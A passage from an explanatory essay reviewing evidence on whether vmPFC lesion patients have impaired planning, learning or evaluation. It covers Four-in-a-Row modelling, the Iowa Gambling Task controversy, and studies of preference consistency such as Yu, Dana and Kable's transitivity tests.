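The clearest result is that vmPFC patients overlooked more patterns. They also searched less deeply than patients with other lesions, but not reliably less deeply than healthy players. Adjusting for age and education made the difference from healthy players even less certain (p = 0.127). The differences in heuristic quality were not significant.

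### Does this mean broken planning and intact evaluation?

The groups were too small to show that the vmPFC patients' evaluation was normal, although it seems normal in these results while their search is worse, the reverse of the usual account of vmPFC damage. Pairing each of the ten vmPFC patients with each of the eight patients with other lesions gives 80 pairs. For a significant difference, the vmPFC patient has to score lower in about 60 of them. Holton and colleagues' statistics correspond to 65 pairs for search depth and 57 for heuristic quality. Pairing the vmPFC patients with the 30 healthy people gives 300 pairs, and the vmPFC patient had the shallower search in 197 and the lower heuristic quality in 196. In that comparison, the evidence for worse evaluation is almost exactly as strong as the evidence for shallower search.

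Heuristic quality is also not a very sensitive measure of evaluation. When van Opheusden and colleagues had 30 healthy people practise the game, the players searched more deeply and overlooked less, but their heuristic quality fell slightly. The researchers suggest that players in the laboratory may start out about as good as they can get on this measure. Most people who know the rules can see that three in a row is better than two. The rules also set the goal, so even Elliot, who could not decide which restaurant he would prefer, would surely have known that winning is better than losing.

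The patients' clearest problem is overlooking patterns, which this model treats as part of evaluation. Suppose a pair is worth 1 point and three in a row is worth 3, and ignore the other terms. Black has a pair, and white has three in a row with room for a fourth. If black blocks white's line, only black's pair counts, and the score is 1. If black extends the pair to three, the two threes cancel and the score is 0, so black should block. But if the model overlooks white's three, extending the pair scores 3, and black makes the wrong move unless the search goes far enough to find white's winning reply. In that case, the model has generated both moves correctly but chosen badly because its evaluator is degraded.

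A real patient might make the same mistake for a different reason. Holton and colleagues suggest that vmPFC patients may fail to combine everything relevant into one judgement, or may fail to attend to what matters. In the second case they might never notice white's three, which would harm their predictions as well as their evaluations. The researchers propose tracking players' eyes to distinguish the two explanations. The model may also treat too much of people's play as random. Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma (2023), in *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*, compared it with neural networks trained on millions of games and found that it does not capture some regularities in how people play, including combinations of patterns that make people overlook a move.

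Even the shallower search might come from poor evaluation, because the model's scores determine which line it searches next. If the scores keep changing, the search switches between lines and produces several short ones instead of one long one. Holton and colleagues measured depth by running each person's whole fitted model, including its evaluator, on 5,482 positions, so a poor evaluator could reduce the measured depth. Van Opheusden and colleagues found that they could estimate depth and pattern weights separately, so wrong weights alone should not be mistaken for shallow search. But a patient could still stop searching early because distant outcomes matter little to them, which is a fault in evaluation. Holton and colleagues mention this possibility, alongside damage to the patients' internal map of how the game works.

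Healthy players also show that deeper search may not help if evaluation gets worse. Van Opheusden and colleagues gave 30 people 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. With more time, they searched more deeply but also overlooked more patterns, and they did not play better. The researchers think the oversights may have cancelled out the benefit of the extra search.

Looking ahead helps only if it affects the choice. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied language models that write out their reasoning before they move in Four-in-a-Row. They turned this reasoning into trees of possible moves and replies. For every model they compared, they could predict its choices better from the positions one move ahead than from the whole tree, even though the models had also written about later moves. When they removed parts of the reasoning,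 the parts about immediate moves also mattered most. Patients, too, may describe later consequences without using them to choose. Elliot could describe the consequences of an action when Saver asked him to, but this does not show that he used such predictions when he chose a business partner.

### When nobody plans

Holton and colleagues had earlier given a simpler task, the Two-Step task, to 30 vmPFC patients, 19 patients with other lesions and 20 healthy people. The player chooses one of two colours, which leads to one of two pairs of shapes, and then chooses a shape that may bring a reward. Suppose red usually leads to a star and a circle, and blue to a square and a triangle, but the links are swapped on a quarter of turns. A player who chooses red may then land on the square and triangle, pick the square and win. Someone who plans ahead should choose blue next time, because blue usually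 leads to the square, while someone who just repeats whatever was rewarded last time will choose red again.

The three groups did equally well, but this is not evidence that vmPFC patients plan normally, because the participants as a whole showed no reliable sign of planning in their choices (p = 0.368). They slowed down after a swap, so they had learned how the colours and shapes were linked, but they did not seem to use this knowledge when choosing a colour. Older people often plan less on this task, and planning earns little more than repeating rewarded choices. Since the healthy participants were not planning either, the task could not show whether the patients had lost the ability.

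### Mapping the damage in 344 patients

*Lesion mapping of cognitive control and value-based decision making* (Gläscher, Adolphs and colleagues, 2012) covered many more patients, with scores from 344 people with local brain damage, 165 of whom had damage in the frontal lobes. For each tiny cube of brain tissue, the researchers compared patients who had damage there with patients who did not. They used the Iowa Gambling Task to measure choice based on value, and four other tests to measure cognitive control, which includes switching between rules and holding back habitual responses. Before making the maps, they adjusted the scores for differences in verbal ability, spatial ability and memory.

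| Test | What the person does | Where damage lowered scores |
|---|---|---|
| Trail Making | Joins numbers and letters in alternating order | Front part of the left anterior cingulate, on the inner surface of the brain |
| Wisconsin Card Sorting | Works out a sorting rule and notices when it changes | Slightly further forward in the cingulate, and several areas on the right |
| Stroop | Names the ink colour of a word that spells another colour | Left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer surface |
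| Word fluency | Lists words that begin with a given letter | Large areas of the left frontal and parietal lobes, and the insula |
| Iowa Gambling Task | Chooses cards from four decks | Left vmPFC, the right frontal pole and nearby areas |

The areas for the gambling task hardly overlapped with those for the other four tests. Patients with more vmPFC damage also tended to do worse at gambling, although the extent of the damage explained only about 14 per cent of the variation in scores. This is good evidence that cognitive control and value-based choice depend on partly different areas, and helps explain how vmPFC patients can pass so many standard tests. However, the maps include only areas where the effect was statistically significant, so the vmPFC could still contribute to cognitive control.

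Cognitive control also differs from planning. A person can notice that a sorting rule has changed without predicting where any action will lead. None of the four control tests required a series of steps towards a goal. The word fluency test comes closest to generating options, but the words have no consequences to foresee. The gambling task requires players to learn from wins and losses, so it does not measure evaluation alone. Gläscher and colleagues note that researchers often link the right frontal pole, one of the areas the gambling task depended on, to abstract planning.

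Manes and colleagues (2002), in *Decision-making processes following damage to the prefrontal cortex*, included a test of planning. Patients with damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex or to the upper part of the prefrontal cortex's inner surface did badly on it, while patients with damage only to the orbitofrontal cortex did as well as healthy people. Tranel and colleagues also say that vmPFC patients often pass the Tower of London, a puzzle in which a person plans a series of moves to reach a given arrangement. So at least some kinds of planning seem to survive orbitofrontal or vmPFC damage, particularly when someone else has set the goal.

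But the orbitofrontal patients in Manes and colleagues' study also did as well as healthy people on three tests of decision-making, including the Iowa Gambling Task, although they showed some signs of deliberating longer, so they are not examples of people who plan well and judge badly. Both groups that failed the planning test also did badly on the gambling task. Manes and colleagues found no double dissociation between planning and choosing, at least on that task.

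## Does failing the Iowa Gambling Task show a broken evaluator?

Gläscher et al. and Manes et al. both used the Iowa Gambling Task to measure how well people choose. Players aren't told what the decks are worth. They have to try the decks, remember the results, change their minds when a deck turns bad, and then act on what they know. Trouble with any of these could produce a low score, though researchers often take a low score as a sign that a player can't judge what the options are worth.

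### Four decks of cards

*Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994) introduced the game. The player gets a $2,000 loan in play money and turns over cards one at a time from any of four decks that look alike. Every card pays a fixed sum, and some also carry a penalty. The experimenter asks the player to make as much profit as possible, but doesn't say how the decks differ or that the game will end after 100 cards.

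| | Deck A | Deck B | Deck C | Deck D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment on every card | $100 | $100 | $50 | $50 |
| Penalties in ten cards | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Total penalties in ten cards | $1,250 | $1,250 | $250 | $250 |
| Net result of ten cards | -$250 | -$250 | +$250 | +$250 |
| Average result per card | -$25 | -$25 | +$25 | +$25 |

At these rates, a player who took all 100 cards from A and B would lose $2,500, which is more than the loan, while one who took them all from C and D would gain $2,500. Researchers usually score the game by counting the cards taken from C and D and subtracting those taken from A and B. A player who takes 60 cards from C and D and 40 from A and B scores 20.

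The bad decks look better at first. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, point out that one of them pays $100 on each of its first nine cards with no penalty. A player who takes those nine cards is $900 ahead, while nine cards from a good deck would have earned at most $450. The tenth card pays another $100 but carries a $1,250 penalty, which leaves the player $250 behind.

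Bechara and colleagues compared six vmPFC patients with 44 healthy people and nine patients with damage elsewhere in the brain. The healthy players tried every deck, kept returning to A and B for a while, and then switched to C and D. The vmPFC patients began the same way but went back to A and B and took most of their cards there. The nine other patients did as well as the healthy players, although several had poor memories. Elliot played the game four times over several months and never improved, while healthy people who played again did better.

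These results made the task popular, because earlier tests had detected nothing wrong with patients like Elliot. But, as in the experiment with disturbing pictures, the researchers included only vmPFC patients who already made bad decisions in daily life, so others with similar damage might do better.

### Did the patients ignore the future?

Bechara and colleagues considered three reasons why the patients might prefer decks A and B. The patients might be unusually attracted to rewards, untroubled by penalties, or neglectful of future consequences, good or bad. To test these explanations, the researchers made a version in which every card carried an immediate penalty and rewards came only occasionally. The best decks in this version had larger penalties and still larger rewards. A player who was strongly drawn to rewards or indifferent to penalties should have done well, but the patients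 did badly again. The patients also reacted to penalties in the original game. After a large loss they avoided that deck for a while, although they returned to it sooner than healthy players did. Bechara and colleagues concluded that the patients had "myopia" for the future.

Maia and McClelland object that the game has no delayed consequences. A penalty arrives with the card that causes it, and a card from deck A or B loses the player $25 on average as soon as it is turned over. Someone who cared only about the next card could still play well if they had learned what it was likely to bring. This is a good objection, because Elliot's savings disappeared some time after he invested them, whereas a player who takes a bad card loses the money at once. If the patients fail because it takes many cards to learn what each deck is worth, they have at least as much trouble learning from past results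 as looking ahead.

### Patients who could name the bad decks

In 1997, Bechara and his colleagues ran the game again and recorded skin responses in the five seconds before each choice. They also stopped the game after 20 cards, and then after every ten, to ask players what they knew about it. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues report in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005) that healthy players began to have a hunch about the decks at around the 50th card and a clear idea of them at around the 80th. Before they had a hunch, they had already begun to prefer the good decks, and their skin responses were stronger before they chose a bad one. The vmPFC patients had skin responses after wins and losses, but not before their choices.

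According to Dunn and colleagues, three of the ten healthy players never worked out which decks were bad but still chose well, while three of the six patients did work it out and kept choosing badly.

The task's best evidence for a split between planning and evaluation comes from only those three patients. A player who can say that deck B loses money knows where choosing it leads, so ignorance can't explain the choice. However, calling a deck bad is already a judgement of its worth. The patients had evaluated the decks correctly when they answered the question, but their choices did not follow that evaluation. Elliot said in the laboratory that he didn't know what to do, whereas these patients seem to have known and done something else. The brain may have one evaluator for answering questions and another for making choices, with only the second damaged in these patients. Or they may have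 had a single evaluator that still worked but no longer influenced their actions.

### How much do healthy players know?

Maia and McClelland suspected that the healthy players had known more than they said. The 1997 questions were very general, and people may not mention an idea they are still unsure of. So Maia and McClelland gave 20 students a detailed questionnaire at each pause. The students rated the decks and named the one they would keep if they could use only one from then on. They also estimated each deck's usual win, how many cards in ten brought a loss, and the average loss. From these estimates, the researchers worked out what each student ought to expect from a card:

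$$\text{expected result} = \text{usual win} - \frac{\text{losses in ten cards}}{10} \times \text{average loss}$$

A student who had learned deck B perfectly would answer $100, 1 and $1,250, which gives -$25.

Maia and McClelland counted a choice as good if it came from one of the two decks with the best average results in that student's own experience so far, because decks A and B are ahead early in the game. At every pause, including the first, most students knew which two decks were best by this measure. Almost everyone who was choosing well could also give estimates that justified the choice. Another 20 students answered the original questions, and their answers reproduced the significant results of 1997, which suggests that the difference came from the questions rather than the players. Maia and McClelland add that the 1997 evidence for good choices before any hunch was not statistically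 significant.

The experiment removes the main reason for thinking that something unconscious must have guided the students' choices. Maia and McClelland acknowledge that the students' answers do not prove they used the knowledge they reported when they chose. The same memories might have supplied their answers and, separately, guided their choices.

In their 2005 article, Bechara and colleagues replied that Damasio's theory is about emotional signals, which may be conscious or not, so it doesn't matter how much the students knew. They thought the new results helped their case, because the students had reported the best decks more reliably than they had chosen them, so knowledge alone had not been enough for them to choose well. They also asked why patients who knew which decks were bad had no skin responses before choosing them, if such responses come from conscious knowledge.

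Maia and McClelland (2005) answered that healthy players have a good reason to choose decks they believe are worse. They are still unsure what each deck is worth, so they have to vary their choices to learn more. By the 50th card, at least 80 per cent of the students knew that the $50 decks were the good ones, and the 1997 study had no statistically significant evidence of stronger skin responses to the bad decks before then. Patients could know about the decks without reacting to them if their injury had cut the route from knowledge to the body's reactions, and the same injury might also cut the route from knowledge to choice.

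Dunn and colleagues see the reply from Bechara's group as a retreat, because the group had earlier stressed that the signals work before people know anything. I think that is a fair criticism of the theory, but whether the signals are unconscious matters less for deciding whether the patients' evaluators are broken.

More importantly, healthy students also chose less well than they knew how to. A gap between knowing and choosing is therefore not in itself a sign of brain damage, although only the patients' gap was large enough to lose them money.

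### The same cards in a different order

In *Different Underlying Impairments in Decision-making Following Ventromedial and Dorsolateral Frontal Lobe Damage*, Fellows and Farah (2005) tested whether patients with vmPFC damage did badly only because they kept choosing the decks that had looked better at the start. On the original game, both these patients and patients with damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex did badly. Fellows and Farah then rearranged the cards within each deck, keeping the same payments and penalties, so that the bad decks no longer looked better at the start. In this version, the vmPFC patients played about as well as healthy people, but the dorsolateral patients still did badly.

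This is hard to explain if vmPFC damage stops people from judging what a deck is worth. The reordered game still requires players to weigh frequent wins against occasional large losses, and the patients could do that. They had trouble only when a deck that had looked good turned out to be bad. In the terms used for the man with three plans, their evaluators seemed out of date. Maia and McClelland add that patients without somatic markers should have failed both versions.

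Bechara and colleagues reply that a person needs a signal to stop choosing a deck that used to pay, and that this signal is itself a somatic marker. They also note that many vmPFC patients do very well on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the rule keeps changing. Maia and McClelland answer that the card-sorting test requires a different kind of change. The player has to switch attention from one feature to another, such as from colour to shape, whereas in the gambling task the player has to revise what a particular deck is worth. Animal studies have found a double dissociation between these two abilities.

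Bechara and colleagues also reply by citing an analysis by Julie Stout, who fitted a mathematical model to vmPFC patients' choices and found that the latest result influenced them more than the whole record did. This fits the way patients leave a deck after a large loss and soon return. But it creates a puzzle, because someone who relies on the latest result should return to deck B in the reordered game too, since most of its cards carry no penalty wherever the large one falls. An evaluator with too short a memory and one that sticks to its first impressions would both do badly in the original game, but only the second would be expected to recover when the bad decks no longer look good at first.

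The reordered game also can't show whether the patients had outdated values or trouble suppressing a habit. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* points out that a player has to suppress the old response to change decks. A patient might have correctly lowered the value of deck B and still reached for it. Fellows leaves open whether trouble changing course is a specific problem or part of a wider difficulty in working out what options are worth.

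### Do the body's signals guide the choice?

The skin responses are central to Damasio's explanation because they seem to show the healthy evaluator working before each choice. But many kinds of excitement make sweat glands more active, and a stronger response does not show whether the person expects something good or bad.

In the original task, the bad decks (A and B) also have the larger wins and losses. In an experiment that Dunn and colleagues review, Tomb and colleagues changed the payments so that the good decks had the larger wins and losses. Players still preferred the good decks, but now had stronger skin responses before choosing from them. The responses seem to have followed the size of the wins and losses. Damasio and his colleagues replied that somatic markers can be positive, so a strong response might encourage a choice. That is possible, but the brain would then need another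 signal to tell encouragement from warning, and skin responses do not provide one.

People also don't seem to need these skin responses to play well. When Crone and colleagues tested 96 students on a modified version of the game, only the best-performing third had stronger responses before choosing bad decks than before choosing good ones. The middle third also learned to choose well, but showed no such difference. In a simpler task for monkeys, skin responses came after the animal had decided, while it was waiting for its reward. If people's responses have the same timing, they can't have caused the choice. A patient known as RMB did badly on the gambling task despite normal emotional reactions to pictures.

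A better test is to find people whose brains receive less information from their bodies. By 2005, researchers had tried this with several groups:

- Six people had pure autonomic failure, a disease of the nerves that control the heart, sweat glands and other organs. They chose better than healthy people.
- People with spinal cords severed at the neck did as well as healthy people.
- Twenty people with damage to the nerves that carry sensations to the brain did slightly worse than healthy people, but the researchers had published this result only in conference abstracts.
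- People with epilepsy played once while an implant stimulated the vagus nerve, which carries signals from the body to the brain, and once without stimulation. Their choices improved during the game only with stimulation, but their overall scores were no better.

Defenders of the theory can reply that none of these conditions blocks every route from the body. Signals from the face or from hormones might still get through, or the brain might simulate the missing feelings through Damasio's as-if loop. Dunn and colleagues object that such replies make the theory almost impossible to disprove. The results at least suggest a person can evaluate the decks without most of the usual bodily feedback.

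The vmPFC patients' missing bodily responses may be a separate effect of the injury that impaired their choices. Maia and McClelland point out that the vmPFC has one set of connections to centres that control the body and another to the striatum, a deeper structure that helps select actions. Damage to the striatum also makes it harder to give up a choice that is no longer rewarded. Different parts of the amygdala support bodily reactions and learned choices, and researchers have damaged each part without impairing the other's function. If the vmPFC is organised similarly, a large lesion would usually harm both functions even though neither depends on the other.

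### Who else does badly?

The Iowa Gambling Task would be a more useful test of the vmPFC's evaluator if people with damage to other brain areas passed it. Early results from Iowa suggested that they did, but later studies did not support this. *Dissociable processes underlying decisions in the Iowa Gambling Task* lists poor scores after damage to the amygdala, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the striatum.

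*The Level and Nature of Impairment on the Iowa Gambling Task* (Moore, Naragon-Gainey and colleagues, 2025) combined 25 studies of 994 people with brain injuries and 1,194 healthy people. Overall, the injured people scored a little over half a standard deviation lower on average (g = -0.57). The standard deviation was around 25 points in many of the studies, so the difference is about 14 points, which is equivalent to choosing seven more of the 100 cards from the bad decks instead of the good ones.

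The groups did not differ over the first 20 cards (g = 0.01), while everyone was still learning about the decks. The injured people then fell behind, with differences of -0.28 over the next 20 cards and -0.49 over the 20 after that. So they learned less from playing, or made less use of what they learned, rather than starting with a stronger preference for the bad decks.

This evidence is weaker than the number of participants suggests. Small studies tended to report larger differences, which could be because small studies that found little difference often went unpublished. When Moore and colleagues corrected for this, the estimated difference shrank to -0.20 and was no longer significant (p = 0.333). However, small studies may also have included people with more serious injuries, and if so, the correction is too large. Six of the papers had no healthy comparison group, so the researchers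 used one from another study.

Moore and colleagues wanted to compare injuries in different parts of the brain, but too few studies reported enough detail. They left out the original Iowa papers and those by Fellows and Farah and by Manes and colleagues, which had reported scores in a different form. Their analysis therefore shows that people with brain injuries tend to do worse, but not that vmPFC damage has a special effect. Results from the individual studies they describe conflict on this point. In one, patients with vmPFC damage did worse than healthy people, while patients with dorsolateral damage did not. In another, nine people with frontal strokes and nine with strokes in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, both did worse than healthy people, and the two patient groups' total scores did not differ significantly.

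People with prefrontal damage can still learn which decks to avoid. Besnard and colleagues tested 15 people with prefrontal lesions, who scored 36.5 on average (about 68 good cards), compared with 25.5 (about 63 good cards) for 30 healthy people. The difference was not significant. Not all of the patients' lesions were in the vmPFC, so the result doesn't directly contradict the 1994 study.

Gläscher and colleagues' maps of 344 patients remain better evidence that the vmPFC matters for this task. But a region can matter to a task without performing the part a researcher wants to study. Dorsolateral patients may fail because they can't keep enough results in mind. Hinson and colleagues found that healthy people did worse on a harder version of the game while remembering a string of digits, and that their skin responses before bad choices didn't develop normally. *Neurocomputational Nosology*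 concludes more generally that the task calls on many mental functions at once and isolates none of them.

### What does the score measure?

Healthy people also do worse at the game than the first experiment suggested. Dunn and colleagues report that about 20 per cent of healthy adults take more cards from the bad decks than from the good ones. The largest healthy group in Moore and colleagues' analysis, 1,547 students, had an average score of 1.1, which means they took about 51 good cards and 49 bad ones. Most of these students presumably manage their money and friendships better than Elliot did, so a score near zero can't be a reliable sign of disastrous judgement in daily life.

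Deck B is part of the reason. Nine of its ten cards carry no penalty, and each pays twice as much as a card from deck D. Many healthy players like it, even though it loses as much money as deck A. The usual score counts every card from deck B as a mistake, whether the player has failed to learn about the large penalty or prefers to win often. If healthy players' liking for deck B were hiding the effects of injury, the gap between injured and healthy people might have shrunk in more recent studies, but Moore and colleagues found no sign that it had.

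A person's score can also change a lot from one session to the next. Haynes, Haines and colleagues (2024) note in *Test-retest reliability of the play-or-pass version of the Iowa Gambling Task* that estimates of the task's reliability vary widely between studies, and Moore and colleagues describe it as low to moderate. One cause is that a player who has worked out the decks no longer faces the same problem the second time. Elliot's four poor results are more informative than one would be, but a psychologist who tests a new patient once should not read much into the score.

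Haynes and colleagues point to a further problem. In the original game, every card taken from deck D is a card not taken from deck B, so the score can't distinguish attraction to good decks from avoidance of bad ones. They used a version in which the computer picks a deck and the player decides whether to play or pass. They then fitted a learning model to each person's decisions. After every card, the model updates the value E that the player expects from that deck:

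$$E_{\text{new}} = E_{\text{old}} + A\,(x - E_{\text{old}})$$

Here x is the card's result, and A is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The model allows one learning rate for gains and another for losses. Suppose a player starts deck B with no expectations and a learning rate of 0.3 for gains. After nine wins of $100, the player values the deck at about $96. The tenth card brings a net loss of $1,150. If the learning rate for losses is also 0.3, the value drops to about -$278, and the player has good reason to leave. If it is only 0.05, the value drops to about $34, which is still higher than the true average of either good deck. With the lower rate, the player's evaluator is miscalibrated because it learns too little from the loss.

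The model also tracks how often each deck wins, regardless of the amount. A player who gives this a lot of weight will like deck B even after learning from its penalty. Two people with the same score can therefore have different settings, which researchers can in principle distinguish by fitting the model. Estimates of these settings are more reliable when researchers fit both sessions together, because chance variation in any one session then has less influence.

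But the conclusion depends on which model researchers choose. Nedaei Janbesaraei, Hadian Rasanan and colleagues (2024), in *Do Human Reinforcement Learning Models Account for Key Experimental Choice Patterns*, compared six models on data from 1,428 healthy people and patients in 45 datasets, and checked which patterns of choice each model could produce. The model that performed best, Value plus Sequential Exploration, combines what players have learned about the decks with a tendency to try decks they have not used recently. If this is right, players choose some cards from bad decks out of curiosity, as Maia and McClelland had suggested, and those choices may look like poor evaluation in a model without exploration. Even so, the model that performs best across a large mixture of people may not show what has gone wrong in vmPFC patients.

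### Different faults, same low score

Each fault in this table could make a player take too many cards from decks A and B. Fellows and Farah's results with reordered decks most strongly suggest slow revision or a persistent habit in vmPFC patients, but the fault may differ between patients, and one patient may have several.

| Fault | What happens in the game | Is the evaluator at fault? |
|---|---|---|
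| Poor memory for results | The player loses track of which deck carried the large penalty | No, but it has too little information |
| Weak learning from losses | A penalty barely lowers the deck's value | Yes, it is miscalibrated |
| Too much weight on the latest card | The player leaves deck B after a penalty and returns after a few wins | Yes, its values are unstable |
| Slow revision | The player still values decks A and B for their early wins | Yes, it is out of date |
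| Counting wins instead of money | The player prefers deck B because it usually wins | Yes, it is fixed on one attribute |
| Noisy values | The player's favourite deck changes for no good reason | Yes, it is degraded |
| A persistent habit | The player knows that a deck has turned bad but still reaches for it | No, its verdict fails to control the choice |
| Frequent exploration | The player keeps trying the bad decks to learn more about them | Not necessarily |
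| Enjoyment of risk, or indifference to play money | The player understands the decks and doesn't mind losing | No, the player wants something other than profit |

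## Do patients fail to judge options, or to learn what they are worth?

Some of these faults affect how a player learns from a card, and others affect how the player chooses the next one. Before each card, the player compares the values of the four decks and picks one. Afterwards, the player compares the result with the chosen deck's value and adjusts that value. In the learning model that Haynes and colleagues fitted, both steps use the same number, E, as the deck's value.

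Suppose a player values deck B at $60 a card and deck D at $25, then draws the large penalty in deck B. If the player learns nothing from the penalty, deck B stays at $60 and the player chooses it again. A second player lowers deck B to -$20, but this player's values fluctuate, so deck B sometimes still ranks above deck D. Both players take too many cards from deck B. In a full game, a player compares the decks and adjusts their values 100 times, so the score can't show whether the comparing or the adjusting went wrong.

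The distinction also matters for AI agents, whose evaluators may be used only during training or also when the agent chooses. The simplest way to test patients' judgement alone is to offer them choices that require no learning, such as whether they prefer apples or pears.

### Learning a rule and failing to drop it

In reversal learning, a person learns that one option is rewarded and another isn't, and then the two swap without warning. In a 2003 experiment by Fellows and Farah, vmPFC patients learned which option was rewarded at first but had trouble after the swap. According to Fellows, patients who do worse on this kind of test also cope worse in everyday life.

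A patient who could not evaluate options at all could not have learned the first rule, because that also requires noticing which option is rewarded. Patients seem to have trouble when an old value has to change. As in the gambling task, the cause could be either slow revision of that value or a persistent habit.

A monkey experiment suggests another explanation. In *Separable Learning Systems in the Macaque Brain*, Walton, Behrens and colleagues (2010) had monkeys choose among three options whose rewards kept changing. After orbitofrontal damage, the monkeys had trouble finding the best option when the rewards changed, and they switched between options more than before instead of staying with the old one. Walton and his colleagues concluded that the monkeys could no longer tell which of their choices had earned a reward. Suppose a monkey picks a red picture four times, then picks a blue one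 and gets a treat. A healthy monkey learns that blue led to the treat, but a monkey with this impairment may give some of the credit to red because it has chosen red so often lately. It could then compare red and blue correctly and still choose badly, because the values it compares are wrong.

Most vmPFC patients may not have this fault, however. *Medial and orbital frontal cortex in decision making and flexible behavior* places the area that assigns credit at the outer edge of the orbitofrontal cortex, well to the side of the vmPFC. A patient would probably have this fault only if the damage had spread that far.

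Gueguen, Cutler and colleagues (2025), in *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others*, studied learning without any switch. They tested 28 vmPFC patients, an unusually large group, along with 21 patients with damage elsewhere and 124 healthy people. On each turn, a participant chose between two unfamiliar symbols. One gave points on 75 per cent of turns and the other on 25 per cent. In some blocks the points became money for the participant, in others they became money for a stranger (actually a researcher), and in the rest they were worth nothing.

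The vmPFC patients picked the better symbol 57 per cent of the time when they played for the stranger, which was not significantly better than guessing (p = 0.057). They beat chance when they played for themselves or for nobody. Both comparison groups did better for themselves than for nobody, but the vmPFC patients did equally well in these two conditions.

Gueguen and her colleagues then fitted a learning model with separate learning rates for good and bad surprises. The vmPFC patients learned less from good results for the stranger than from the same results when nobody benefited. They also learned more from bad results for the stranger than from bad results for themselves.

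So these patients could learn which symbol paid, at least while the payoffs stayed the same, but how well they learned depended on who got the money. They learned better from points that were worth nothing than from the stranger's points, though the two should have meant equally little to them if they simply didn't care about the stranger. The experiment doesn't rule out a fault in choosing. The model includes a measure of how randomly people choose, given the values they have learned. The patients did not differ significantly from healthy people on this measure (p = 0.07), but there was little evidence for or against a difference.

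### Apples, pears and bananas

Suppose a woman picks an apple over a pear, a pear over a banana, and then a banana over an apple. If she always took the fruit with the higher score, her scores would have to satisfy

$$V(\text{apple}) > V(\text{pear}) > V(\text{banana}) > V(\text{apple})$$

which is impossible, because the apple would have to score higher than itself. No fixed set of scores can produce this cycle. It could cost her money, too. If she would pay a penny each time to swap her fruit for one she prefers, a trader could lead her round the circle for as long as her pennies lasted.

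Fellows and Farah used this idea in 2007, when they asked people to choose between pairs of foods, colours and famous people. Nobody won or lost anything, so there were no results to learn from. Patients with vmPFC damage still contradicted themselves more often than healthy people or patients with other frontal damage.

Henri-Bhargava, Simioni and Fellows (2012), in *Ventromedial frontal lobe damage disrupts the accuracy, but not the speed*, repeated the test with 15 vmPFC patients, eight patients with frontal damage elsewhere and 23 healthy people. The test used 12 items from each of five categories: fruits, vegetables, colours, landscapes and puppies. Each person chose between every pair of items within a category, making 330 choices in total. The researchers ranked the items by how often the person had picked them, and counted an error whenever the person picked a lower-ranked item over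 a higher-ranked one.

The vmPFC patients averaged about 29 errors each, or 9 per cent of their choices. Healthy people made significantly fewer errors, and so did the other frontal patients, though their difference was only just significant (p = 0.05). To check that the patients weren't careless, the researchers also had them judge which of two men looked older, which of two lines was longer and which of two blues was purer. The groups did about equally well on these judgements. In a set of 66 pairs, the vmPFC patients made three more errors on preferences than on these judgements, compared with 1.5 more for the other frontal patients and 1.1 more for healthy people.

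The patients took about as long to choose as healthy people did, and slowed down much as healthy people do when they liked two items about equally. If their evaluators were flat, every choice would have been close, so they would have been slow throughout, or quick and indifferent throughout. If their evaluators were impulsive, they would have answered too soon. Henri-Bhargava and colleagues concluded that the patients gave each item a distinct value, but that the value changed from one choice to the next. This matches the noisy evaluator in the table at the start.

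Joseph Kable and his colleagues found similar inconsistency with real food. They asked people to choose between combinations of juice boxes and chocolate bars (Medical Xpress, 2011). Suppose someone picks four juices and one bar over two juices and three bars, but later picks two juices and two bars over five juices and one bar. If they always prefer more to less, these choices are inconsistent. The second choice added a juice to the option they had picked and removed a bar from the one they had rejected, so they should have kept the same preference. The vmPFC patients made more inconsistent choices of this kind. But seven of the vmPFC patients in Henri-Bhargava's experiment had also taken part in this one, so the two studies are not independent.

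### Unsteady scores or no scores?

A cycle rules out fixed scores, but it can arise in two ways. The woman's evaluator may be noisy, so that her scores drift and she would usually pick the apple over the banana but happened not to this time. Or she may have no scores, only a rule for each pair, in which case she would pick the banana over the apple every time and arguably has no evaluator.

Asking about each pair once can't separate these cases. Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, therefore asked about the same pairs 15 times. They tested 13 vmPFC patients, ten other frontal patients and 20 healthy people, who chose between artworks, brands of chocolate and gambles. If a person always chooses by some ranking, but the ranking can change between choices, then for any three items

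$$P_{xy} + P_{yz} - P_{xz} \leq 1$$

where P_xy is the proportion of times the person picks x over y. Suppose the woman picks the apple over the pear 80 per cent of the time and the pear over the banana 80 per cent of the time. She then has to pick the apple over the banana at least 60 per cent of the time. If she does so 70 per cent of the time, the sum is 0.8 + 0.8 - 0.7 = 0.9, and drifting scores can explain her choices. If she does so only 20 per cent of the time, the sum is 1.4, and they can't.

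In the first of these cases, the woman would still produce many cycles. If her answers were independent, a cycle would appear in about 22 per cent of rounds in which she saw each pair once. This is why Yu and colleagues distrust counting cycles.

Each person took the test three times, once for each kind of item. The vmPFC patients passed all 39 tests, the other frontal patients failed one of 30, and the healthy people failed five of 60. The test is demanding because only about 5 per cent of all possible patterns of choice satisfy the inequalities. So the vmPFC patients seemed to choose by what they liked, but their preferences were less stable. When one patient was offered the artworks they had picked most and least often overall, they chose the first only nine times out of 15.

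The researchers also fitted a model in which evidence for one item or the other builds up, with random variation, until it is strong enough for a choice. This variation was greater in the vmPFC patients (0.12) than in healthy people (0.09) or other frontal patients (0.07). No other parameter differed significantly between the groups.

This is the best evidence for a fault in judging, but the fault looks small. In a separate set of choices that each person made only once, 9.9 per cent of the vmPFC patients' choices went against their own ranking, compared with 5.7 per cent for healthy people. Only four of the 13 patients were clearly worse than healthy people when compared individually. The figure for the other frontal patients was 9.1 per cent, so the problem was not specific to the vmPFC on this measure. Yu and her colleagues had also chosen items of nearly equal worth, where a little noise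 changes many choices and each mistake loses little value. The same amount of noise would seldom lead anyone to prefer a terrible investment to a good one.

### Monkeys that could switch but not revalue

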